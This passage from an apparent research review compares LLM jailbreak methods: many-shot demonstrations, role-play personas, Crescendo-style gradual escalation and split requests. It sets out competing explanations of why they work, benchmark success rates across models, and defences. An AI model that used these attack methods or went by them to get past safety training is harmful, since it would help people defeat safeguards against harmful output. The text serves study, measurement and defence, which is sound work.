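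| 144 | 9 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 256 | 12 | 99.8% | 99.99% |

The first four demonstrations add 1.5 to the log-odds, while the last four of 64 add only about 0.2. But the probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $\sqrt{N}$. It hardly moves until the log-odds come close to zero, then climbs quickly and levels off. A tester who stopped at 16 demonstrations would see the behaviour about 5% of the time and might not expect 50% at 64.

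Raising the prior by 3 multiplies the initial odds by about 20, and it moves the point of even odds from 64 demonstrations to 16. In general, that point is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Lowering the prior from −6 to −12 would move it to 256. On this account, safety training that only lowers the prior delays the change in behaviour but doesn't prevent it. Raising the intercept of the power law has much the same effect.

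### How well does the belief model fit?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of yes-or-no questions, each about one persona. The personas were based on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations of answers that fit a persona and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The 70B model needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona.

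Another test used a labelling task instead of a persona. The demonstrations gave financial news the wrong sentiment labels, and the model had to learn them. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, although the model needed many more demonstrations than in the persona tests.

The researchers also changed the prior separately from the demonstrations, through a technique called activation steering. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activity for answers that fit the persona and answers that didn't, and added a multiple $m$ of this difference at one layer. The formula then gains a term:

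$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $a$ sets how strongly steering affects the log-odds. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and steering away increased it, as the formula predicts. The predicted and measured points of even odds had a correlation of 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Applying this model to role play is a conjecture, because Bigelow and colleagues shifted the prior by editing activations directly, not by writing role-play prompts. If a written persona raised the prior in the same way, role play and many-shot jailbreaking would be two inputs to one process, and the right-hand column of the table would describe their combination. But a role-play prompt might supply evidence instead, or do something else entirely. Steering also has limits, since answers fell back to chance at large values of $m$ and steering had no clear effect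 in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

The correlations are impressive, but they cover a narrow kind of behaviour. The held-out data came from other steering strengths, so they don't test whether the formula extends to longer prompts. Each answer was a single yes or no, whereas a harmful request usually needs a long reply that the model could abandon halfway. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts.

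The belief model also partly conflicts with the power law, even though the exponent came from that law. In the invented example, the negative log-probability of the behaviour falls from 3.05 at 16 demonstrations to 0.69 at 64. Under a power law with no floor, it would fall by the same factor over the next fourfold increase, to about 0.16 at 256, which is a probability of 85%. The belief model gives 99.8%. Measurements on long prompts could distinguish the two curves, though averaging over questions of unequal difficulty would blur the difference.

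### Does training change only the prior?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different formula from similar assumptions. For two competing behaviours, the expected probability of the next demonstrated answer after $n$ demonstrations is

$$\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

The priors of the demonstrated behaviour and its rival are $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of the demonstrated answer under each behaviour, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from a demonstration. The evidence grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, unlike in the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues.

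That difference affects how much a defender gains by lowering the prior. Suppose $K$ is 1, and a harmful answer has a probability of 90% under the harmful behaviour and 30% under the safe one. Each demonstration then triples the odds of the harmful behaviour. If safety training makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only about six more demonstrations to make up for it. With the square-root growth of the earlier example, the number of demonstrations needed rises much faster as the prior falls, because doubling the distance from even odds quadruples that number.

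Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve. They first tested the formulas on small models trained from scratch on artificial sequences from five known sources. They used each formula to predict the remaining 95% of a learning curve from its first 5%. The Bayesian law had the lowest normalised error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

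The four formulas performed much more similarly on real models. Arora and colleagues fitted them to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality questions and many-shot prompts built from HarmBench. The formulas' average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore say that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning, but they don't claim to have shown that models learn this way.

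They also used the fitted parameters to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the fitted belief in those behaviours still rose to near its maximum. They conclude that tuning changed how readily the model adopted a behaviour without changing its knowledge of that behaviour.

Results from the small models suggest that this depends on how developers train a model and for how long. Modest fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, though in larger models the priors changed only after more fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation also changed the models' knowledge of the behaviours, including the favoured behaviour, and all four formulas then fitted less well. So the Llama result doesn't rule out that enough safety training could do more than lower a prior.

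### Evidence against harmful behaviour

If harmful demonstrations count as evidence, safe ones should count against them. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, work this out for models that read images as well as text. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. For $k$ demonstrations, of which a share $r$ is harmful, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

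$$L_0 + k\,\bigl(r\alpha - (1-r)\beta\bigr)$$

where $L_0$ is the prior, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the average evidence from a harmful and a safe demonstration. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the exponent above.) The expression in brackets becomes negative when safe demonstrations outweigh harmful ones, and adding more of the same mixture then makes the model safer.

They also separate the mode from the outcome. The jailbreak probability is

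$$p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,q$$

where $q$ is the probability of the harmful mode, and $p_h$ and $p_s$ are the chances of a harmful answer in the harmful and safe modes. If $p_h$ were 70%, success could never exceed 70%, however many demonstrations the attacker supplied. A plateau in a success curve is therefore no objection to belief updating.

To test the assumption of two modes, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues recorded the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of demonstrations and fitted one to four clusters to them. Two clusters fitted best on a measure that penalises extra complexity. This is limited support for the assumption, because the internal states behind refusals and compliant answers would probably differ under any theory, and finding two clusters doesn't show how the model moves between them.

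The word "belief" can also mislead when a conversation becomes long. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports large shifts in GPT-5 after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to gradual shifts from reading and research. The models' stated beliefs and their behavior often diverged, which would be hard to explain if a single quantity governed both. The persona tests can't reveal such a gap because they only measure whether the model says it would make a statement.

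### Context as temporary fine-tuning

The second explanation concerns the model's internal computation. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that reading $N$ harmful demonstrations affects the model almost as fine-tuning on them would, but only until the conversation ends.

The argument starts from an algebraic identity. In each layer of a transformer, attention gathers information from earlier text into a vector, which the layer then multiplies by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A$ be the vector without a demonstration and $\Delta A$ what the demonstration adds to it. Then

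$$W(A + \Delta A) = \left(W + \frac{(W\Delta A)A^{\top}}{\lVert A\rVert^2}\right)A$$

The left-hand side, with the original weights and a changed input, gives the same result as the right-hand side, with the original input and changed weights. One can therefore describe any effect of the context at this step as a temporary change to the weights.

The identity holds for every kind of context, including harmless text, so it can't by itself show that harmful demonstrations act like harmful training. That takes a further claim, that the temporary change points in the same direction as a fine-tuning step on the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues support it with an approximation for the change in the model's internal state $Z$ for a request $x$:

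$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

$\theta$ is the weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on demonstration $i$, and $\eta$ is the effective size of the update. The approximation is accurate only for small updates, but the effect it is supposed to explain is large enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

A more basic problem is that this formula averages the contributions of all $N$ examples, while the same paper's formula for ordinary fine-tuning adds them up. Ten copies of one demonstration would give the same average as a single copy. Unless $\eta$ grows with $N$, the approximation doesn't explain why longer attacks work better, which is the main fact to explain about many-shot jailbreaking.

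The experimental evidence is more persuasive than the derivation. Chen and colleagues put between 1 and 16 demonstrations before the same harmful request and recorded the model's final internal state before it answered. They plotted these states on axes derived from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The states lay among those for harmful prompts with one demonstration, moved progressively towards the harmless side with 2, 4 and 8, and were on that side with 16. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But belief updating would also predict a gradual drift, so the result isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

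The position of a safe example is more informative. Chen and colleagues added one harmful question, answered with a refusal, to attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the attacks' success rates on HarmBench.

| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot jailbreaking | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the context | 42.5% | 55.8% |
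| After the final request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

A belief model that only counts examples predicts no effect of position. Fine-tuning does allow for one, since the most recent training steps can have the most influence. But the example at the end is also the only one that comes after the request. These models read from left to right, so it can't change the internal state at the request, as the paper's explanation supposes it does. It can affect only what follows it, where the answer begins. The simplest explanation may be that a refusal just before the answer makes another refusal likely.

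Belief updating and implicit fine-tuning could both be correct accounts of many-shot jailbreaking. A Bayesian formula describes how a model's answers depend on the prompt, while implicit fine-tuning describes, in terms of weights, how the model might compute those answers.

### Does the model fail to recognise harm?

The third explanation fits gradual escalation best. If every step looks harmless given the steps before it, the model may never reach a point where it would refuse. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues looked for signs of this inside Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers retrain a model so that its internal states for harmful content differ sharply from the original ones, which disrupts the answer.

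Circuit breakers had worked well against single-message attacks. Their developers reported that such attacks, when not covered in training, succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful objectives succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original model. The rate against the model with circuit breakers ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% depending on the objective. The 3.8% figure comes from different requests and a different judge, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but circuit breakers clearly gave much less protection against Crescendo.

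To see why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to use the model's internal states to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. It was more than 99% accurate on ordinary single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final answers of five successful Crescendo conversations they had carried out by hand. They kept the wording of each answer fixed and varied only how much of the earlier conversation preceded it.

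When more of the conversation preceded the answer, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's words as harmful. Adding the first earlier exchange usually produced the largest drop. When a direct request replaced the conversation, the same answer looked much more harmful. So the conversation history changed how the model represented identical text, in the direction the explanation predicts.

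Whether the model had written the earlier replies itself seemed to matter little. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical results. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some cases but had little effect in others, where the user's questions were probably responsible. This fits the finding that conversations copied from one model often work on another, and counts against the idea that escalation depends on a model giving extra weight to its own words.

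However, the classifier was trained on single-turn examples and may have responded to some other difference between those and a long conversation, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The sample is also small, with five conversations and two versions of one model. A useful control would put an unrelated conversation of the same length before the answer.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached a different conclusion after studying Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They examined the model's internal state at the end of the user's message rather than its answer. Zhao and colleagues had found in 2025 that a model's state at the last word of a request reflects whether the request is harmful, while its state at the marker that ends the turn reflects whether it will refuse, so its state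 can reflect harm even when it complies.

Husieva and Alvarez computed the average difference in the model's internal state between harmful and harmless conversations on matched topics, and tested how well that difference separated new cases. Separation generally improved as the attacks went on. It was best when the model had the full conversation, and usually got worse when they removed the history or compressed it into one message. Information about harm seemed to build up over the turns, the opposite of what one would expect if the attack hid it.

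Husieva and Alvarez also compared the direction that marked harmfulness with the one that separated successful from failed attacks, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. The two directions were only weakly aligned. They suggest that multi-turn attacks work even though the model represents the harm, because that representation is only loosely connected to refusal.

These results don't directly contradict those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, because a model could represent the user's message as harmful and still represent its own answer as harmless. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar pattern in role play, where the signs of harm faded between the request and the answer. If the same happens in escalation, the model detects harm in the request but doesn't go on to refuse, so "failure to recognise" is the wrong name for the problem.

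That conclusion would be premature, though. Later turns in an attack are often more openly harmful, which makes them easier to separate from harmless conversations whether or not the model uses that information. The study compared harmful attacks with harmless ordinary dialogue, so the measured direction may partly reflect the style of an attack rather than its harmfulness. That direction carried over unevenly from one attack to another. The study is correlational, and Husieva and Alvarez didn't test whether changing these internal states would change the answers.

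### Which explanation fits which method?

The table gives a judgement of how well the three explanations fit each method, based on the evidence so far.

| Method | Belief updating | Implicit fine-tuning | Harm unrecognised, or recognised without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Best fit, mainly for personas | Plausible; hard to tell from belief updating | Possible as an effect of the demonstrations |
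| Role-play framing | Conjecture: a higher prior | Poor fit; usually no examples | Some support from internal measurements |
| Gradual escalation | Possible but incomplete | Possible but incomplete | Best fit; unclear which of the two |
| Repeating a request in new conversations | No | No | Not needed |
| Splitting a request across conversations | No | No | Best fit, since the harm isn't visible in any one conversation |

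Even for many-shot jailbreaking, belief updating does not account for the apparent effect of length alone that Kim and colleagues saw with harmless text. Gradual escalation is even harder to explain with a simple belief model. In the swear-word experiment by Russinovich and colleagues, the earlier exchanges got the model to comply with an indirect request but not with one that named the word. If those exchanges had only strengthened the model's belief that it was a compliant assistant, both requests should have been more likely to succeed. The difference makes more sense if the model reacts to how harmful the final request appears. Belief updating can explain this if each request has its own prior, but that makes the theory harder to test.

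In the invented example, repeating an attempt raises the chance of success much less than adding demonstrations does. With a prior of −6 and no demonstrations, each attempt succeeds about 0.25% of the time, so 64 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time. With 64 demonstrations in the prompt, a single attempt has a 50% chance. Persuasion could change the prior or how harmful a request appears, but the experiments on it measured compliance and didn't separate these possibilities.

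Successful attacks of different kinds also unsurprisingly leave a model in an internal state similar to the one harmless prompts produce, because a model about to answer has to differ internally from one about to refuse. Finding the same end state after demonstrations, a persona and an escalating conversation would therefore be little evidence that the three attacks reached it in the same way.

### An experiment to separate them

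A fair comparison would use one open-weight model and one set of requests that it reliably refuses. Testers would place demonstrations, a persona or an escalating conversation before each request, with harmless text of equal length as a control. They would measure the log-odds that the model complies, its internal signal for harmfulness at the request, and its internal signal for refusal just before the answer.

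Combining a persona with different numbers of demonstrations would test the belief-updating explanation. In the invented example, a persona that raises the prior log-odds by 3 should add 3 however many demonstrations there are. A persona that acts like 16 extra demonstrations would also add 3 on its own, but only about 0.7 alongside 64 others. Shuffling the demonstrations would be another test, since their order shouldn't affect a model that only adds up evidence.

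To test implicit fine-tuning, the tester would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations used in the prompt. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning and prompting should shift the model's internal state for each request in nearly the same direction. A second copy, fine-tuned on harmless examples in the same format, would show how much of any agreement comes from the format alone.

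Answering the question about harm requires an intervention. During a successful escalation, the tester would strengthen the internal harmfulness signal in some runs and the refusal signal in others. If strengthening the harmfulness signal brings refusals back, that signal had probably been too weak. If only strengthening the refusal signal works, and the harmfulness signal was already as strong as for a direct request, the model detected the harm but this didn't lead it to refuse. The tester would also need to try each intervention on harmless requests, because the edits that Chowdhury and colleagues made to restore refusals also made their models refuse many harmless requests.

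## Which method succeeds most often, and can the published rates be compared?

Nobody has shown which of the four methods succeeds most often against current models. Some multi-turn attacks succeeded on more than 90% of requests in their developers' own tests, and so did the best role-play prompts of 2023. But each team usually chooses its own requests, attempt limits and judge, and the ranking of the attacks changes when someone else tests them all under the same conditions.

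*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to explain why some attack success rates can't be compared. If doctors compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a larger sample won't help, because the two numbers measure different things. Attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. First, they must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers and what the attacker may do. Second, the judge must measure those quantities accurately.

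Jailbreak studies often compare a success rate for single attempts with a rate for the best of many attempts, which measure different things. Model settings can also make comparisons misleading. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly a model chose its words, the average success rate for one attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings. But the distribution of successes across requests changed a lot, so two settings with similar success rates after one attempt can have very different rates after fifty.

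### Five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions

The best controlled comparison covers only multi-turn attacks. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested five such attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door attack escalate gradually. Chain of Attack follows a planned progression of topics, ActorBreaker can switch between people or things connected with the topic, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan and revise the conversation.

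The team first ran each attack with its published settings and its own judge, with up to 50 interactions. They then counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two were the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and foot-in-the-door, and the third scored harmfulness on a five-point scale. Finally, they kept this rule and limited each attack to ten interactions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

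| Attack | GPT-4o: own settings and judge | GPT-4o: own settings, three judges | GPT-4o: limited budget, three judges | GPT-5: own settings and judge | GPT-5: limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 72.6 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 25.2 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10.7 |
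| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 7.6 |

The foot-in-the-door attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 138 of the 159 behaviours according to its own judge, but all three judges agreed on only 28 successes. When all three had to agree, Crescendo moved from fourth place to first on GPT-4o, and from last to second on GPT-5, because its success rate fell less than those of the other attacks.

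The attacks' success rates also fell for different reasons. On GPT-4o, the foot-in-the-door attack's entire drop came from the stricter judging, and the smaller budget didn't lower its rate any further. ActorBreaker's rate fell about 21 points because of the stricter judging and another 24 because of the smaller budget. Applying a single correction factor for a lenient judge or a large budget therefore wouldn't make published rates comparable.

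With 159 behaviours, a rate near 67% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming on GPT-4o and X-Teaming's lead on GPT-5 are both too small to tell which attack is better. The gap between either of them and the foot-in-the-door attack on GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

Requiring three judges to agree is a strict standard that can miss real successes. If each judge independently missed 10% of them, only 73% would be counted. Some of these attacks also use a judge's verdict to decide whether to continue, so a lenient judge may end the conversation at a partial answer that other judges then reject. The foot-in-the-door attack might do better than 17.6% if a stricter judge guided it from the start.

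Even the controlled ranking applies only to particular programs, not to gradual escalation in general, since combining parts of two of the attacks outperformed both on most of the models tested. The later turns may also contribute little to a multi-turn attack's success. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a multi-turn test with three judges, three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round, when the attacker presented the harmful aim as academic or operational work. Four cases are very few, but they are a reason to record the turn at which each attack succeeds. *ADVERSA* also suggests that the judge models' safety training may interfere with their verdicts, as it apparently did when Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge Crescendo.

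### Demonstrations, fiction and persuasion under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares a wider range of methods, but on small models and with unequal budgets. It tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same three judges as its repeated-request baseline. The table gives average success rates across the three models.

| Attack | Target answers allowed per request | Keyword filter | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
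|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty demonstrations | 1 | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| Nested fiction | 1 | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Repeated rewriting | Up to 25 | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| Translation into less common languages | 4 | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Plain request | 1 | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranks first among the attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers checked 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, so the keyword filter passes them, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

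The results for fiction are harder to explain, because the trained classifier found no successes where the language-model judge found a 37% success rate. One judge may be badly wrong about harmful content inside a story, or the two may define success differently. Without human labels for the same answers, we can't tell which judge to trust.

Persuasion has a higher success rate than fiction when a language model judges the answers, but the researchers allowed five tries for persuasion and only one for fiction. When they allowed five for fiction on Vicuna, fiction's success rate rose from 32% to 66%. Persuasion reached 100% on the same model, but it still had the advantage of being judged by the language model that wrote its prompts.

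The figure for demonstrations is weak evidence of how well many-shot jailbreaking works. Twenty demonstrations are few for this attack, and even 32 had only a modest effect on Claude 2.0. Llama 2 and Vicuna also had a context limit of 2,048 tokens, so all twenty could fit only if they averaged no more than about 100 tokens each. Nearly all the successes came from Vicuna, which answered a quarter of the requests even when they were asked plainly.

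### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 much newer closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single adversarial prompts. They also ran 1,456 multi-turn conversations across all the models, containing 6,986 attacks. Single-turn success rates ranged from about 2% to 65%, and multi-turn rates from about 8% to 88%. The table gives some of the results.

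| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The models rank differently on the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts better than any of Amazon's three Nova models, but it was far more vulnerable in multi-turn conversations. Only the Nova models had lower attack success rates in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of any model.

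The single prompts already used techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase, so the difference between the columns doesn't show the effect of adding turns. The Nova results may mean that those models are unusually weak against such techniques, not that conversation makes them safer. To isolate the effect of turns, a tester would have to pursue the same goals in both tests and include plain requests as a baseline.

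Cisco's results by strategy are closer to a comparison of the methods in this report. Across all 15 models, role play succeeded most often, at 29.89%, and Crescendo-style escalation least often, at 20.04%. Misdirection, reframing a refused request, and splitting a request into parts fell between them. The study didn't include many-shot jailbreaking as a strategy.

In this test, success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. The difference between strategies was ten points, while within each strategy the most vulnerable model's rate exceeded the least vulnerable model's by 80 to 89 points. Crescendo's low figure doesn't contradict its good results in MT-JailBench, because MT-JailBench compared five specific programs, none of them a plain role-play attack, while Cisco grouped its conversations into broad families.

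Conley and Chang report the percentage of attacks that succeeded, while Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of behaviours for which an attack eventually succeeded. The rates aren't comparable, because Conley and Chang's conversations contained nearly five attacks on average. Having several attacks in a conversation also affects the margins of error. Each model faced about 466 attacks, which gives GPT-5.4's rate a margin of about four points if the attacks were independent. If attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together, the roughly 97 conversations per model would give a margin of nearly nine points. Many of the smaller differences between models could then be due to chance.

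A different mix of topics could also change the overall rate substantially. Multi-turn success was 61.33% for murder but 3.70% for bomb threats, each based on fewer than 80 attacks across all the models. Conley and Chang warn that Cisco chose some prompts because they had worked well before, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. They also used success labels from Cisco's existing testing process without judging the answers again, which makes it hard to tell how strict the labels are.

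Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a fall in multi-turn attack success from 88.30% to 43.47%. A published rate for this model is therefore of little use unless the source also states whether reasoning was on.

Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Cisco also sells AI security, and says in its summary that the study is meant to inform products such as its AI Defense. This doesn't invalidate the measurements, but independent testers should repeat them. Several of the companies have also released newer models since May.

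The summary's broadest claim is that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates tended to be wider at companies whose public statements emphasise capability and narrower at those that emphasise safety. This claim has little support, because the study covers only five companies and at one of them the pattern is reversed.

### Where many-shot jailbreaking fits

The main many-shot result on a public benchmark comes from a 2024 HarmBench replication by Anil and colleagues. Many-shot jailbreaking had a 31% success rate on Claude 2.0, compared with only 2% for the best automated attack in HarmBench's own tests. Those tests recorded no successes on that model for persuasion, a set of human-written jailbreaks, or plain requests.

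A lenient judge probably doesn't explain that lead. The team used GPT-4 in place of HarmBench's classifier, and the two agreed on 91% of about 200,000 samples. In 77% of the disagreements, HarmBench's classifier labeled the answer harmful and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 was therefore stricter overall, and many-shot jailbreaking seems to have been much stronger than those other attacks on Claude 2.0. However, the comparison did not include gradual escalation, and the model dates from 2023.

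The success rate above 70% for human attackers, cited earlier, comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study at the data company Scale by Li, Han and colleagues (2024). It covered 240 HarmBench behaviours and produced 537 successful conversations, averaging about five prompts each. The study also combined six automated attacks, counting a success if any one of them worked, which is fairer to automated attacks than reporting only the best one. But skilled human attackers can change tactics whenever they like, so their success rate can't be attributed to any one method.

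The table puts these headline results side by side.

| Result | Target | Requests | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | 200 from HarmBench | Send a prompt with 128 demonstrations | 31% |
| Crescendo, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 159 from HarmBench | Use up to ten interactions | 67.3% |
| Role play, Conley and Chang | 15 closed models | Cisco's own | Adapt over several turns | 29.89% |
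| Human attackers, Li, Han and colleagues | Models with research defences | 240 from HarmBench | Use any tactic over several turns | Over 70% |

The success rates in the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Crescendo's rate is twice that of many-shot jailbreaking, but the two were tested on different models, GPT-4o and Claude 2.0, which may differ in how well they resist any attack. Role play has the lowest rate, but Cisco's figure averages over models with very different defences. Three of the rows use HarmBench, but with different subsets and different judges.

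Two experiments described earlier each tested many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo on the same target, and Crescendo succeeded more often in both. Its success rate was 56.2%, against 37.0% for many-shot jailbreaking, in Russinovich and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, and 77.0% against 63.5% in Chen and colleagues' tests on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. This is some evidence that Crescendo was the stronger attack on those models. However, Russinovich and colleagues had developed Crescendo, and Chen and colleagues used fairly short many-shot prompts. Neither experiment gives a good idea of how the longest many-shot prompts would compare.

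### The missing comparison

Published success rates seem to hold up under the conditions in which they were measured. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working code and ran each attack under conditions close to the original ones. The success rates differed from the published figures by 5.7 percentage points on average, with overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelling out. The agents got an extra chance to fix attacks that fell more than ten points short, but not attacks that did too well, so the agreement may look slightly better than it should. Still, the main obstacle to comparing papers appears to be their different test conditions rather than unreliable reporting.

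Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same GPT-4o judge, which removes two of the differences between papers. But each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so some could still make many more attempts than others.

*OpenRT* (2026) comes closest to a test of all four methods on recent models. Its 37 attacks include one based on demonstrations, one based on nested fiction, Crescendo, and one that divides a prompt into parts. It tests them with HarmBench requests on models including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. An answer counts as a success only if the single judge, GPT-4o mini, gives it the highest harmfulness score. However, the list has no separate many-shot method, and each attack has its own query budget.

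Attacks with the same name can have very different success rates in different studies. Chain of Attack succeeded less than 10% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *OpenRT*, but 44.7% of the time on GPT-4o in *MT-JailBench*, even with a limited budget and three judges. The gap may be due to differences between the models or between the two versions of the attack.

No published study appears to test all four methods on the same current models with the same judge and budget. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to compare published multi-turn rates because the behaviours, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules differ. They add that a multi-turn study should state whether it resets the conversation between trials, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker has to complete the whole task.

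Even a well-designed study would have trouble giving a many-shot prompt and a conversation the same budget. At about 340 tokens per demonstration, a prompt with 128 demonstrations takes about 43,500 tokens but only one query. If each turn of a ten-turn conversation adds 400 tokens, and the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, the conversation takes ten queries but only about 22,000 tokens. Matching the two methods by queries would therefore allow ten many-shot prompts per conversation, while matching them by tokens would allow about one for every two conversations.

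Whether attempts are counted by runs or by queries can change which attack succeeds more often. In Russinovich and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, Crescendo had a higher success rate than many-shot jailbreaking, including when each attack had ten runs. But a single Crescendo run can take about as many queries as ten many-shot prompts, so it is fairer to compare one Crescendo run with ten many-shot runs. Many-shot jailbreaking then does much better, with a success rate of 86% against Crescendo's 56.2%.

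## Does a defence against one method protect against the others?

Some defences against many-shot jailbreaking also work against gradual escalation, but researchers have tested most defences on only one or two methods. Protection can be narrow. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but some of their other attacks succeeded. How far protection extends depends partly on whether the defence changes the model, changes the prompt or adds a filter around them.

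### Training the model

Anil and colleagues measured how the many-shot power law changed during ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept $C$, which made the model more resistant at the start, but neither reduced the exponent $\alpha$, so further demonstrations weakened that resistance as quickly as before.

Training of this kind protects a model only up to a certain prompt length. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, a factor of 250. If the floor $K$ is zero, keeping the attack just too long to fit in the window requires multiplying $C$ by $250^{\alpha}$. This factor is about 16 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.25.

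Training on the attack itself had the same limit. The team fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. The training raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result, even when those prompts made up half of the relevant training data.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports better results for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks ending in a proper reply, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company hosting the model deletes the special speaker markers from users' text, so an attacker has to invent substitute labels.

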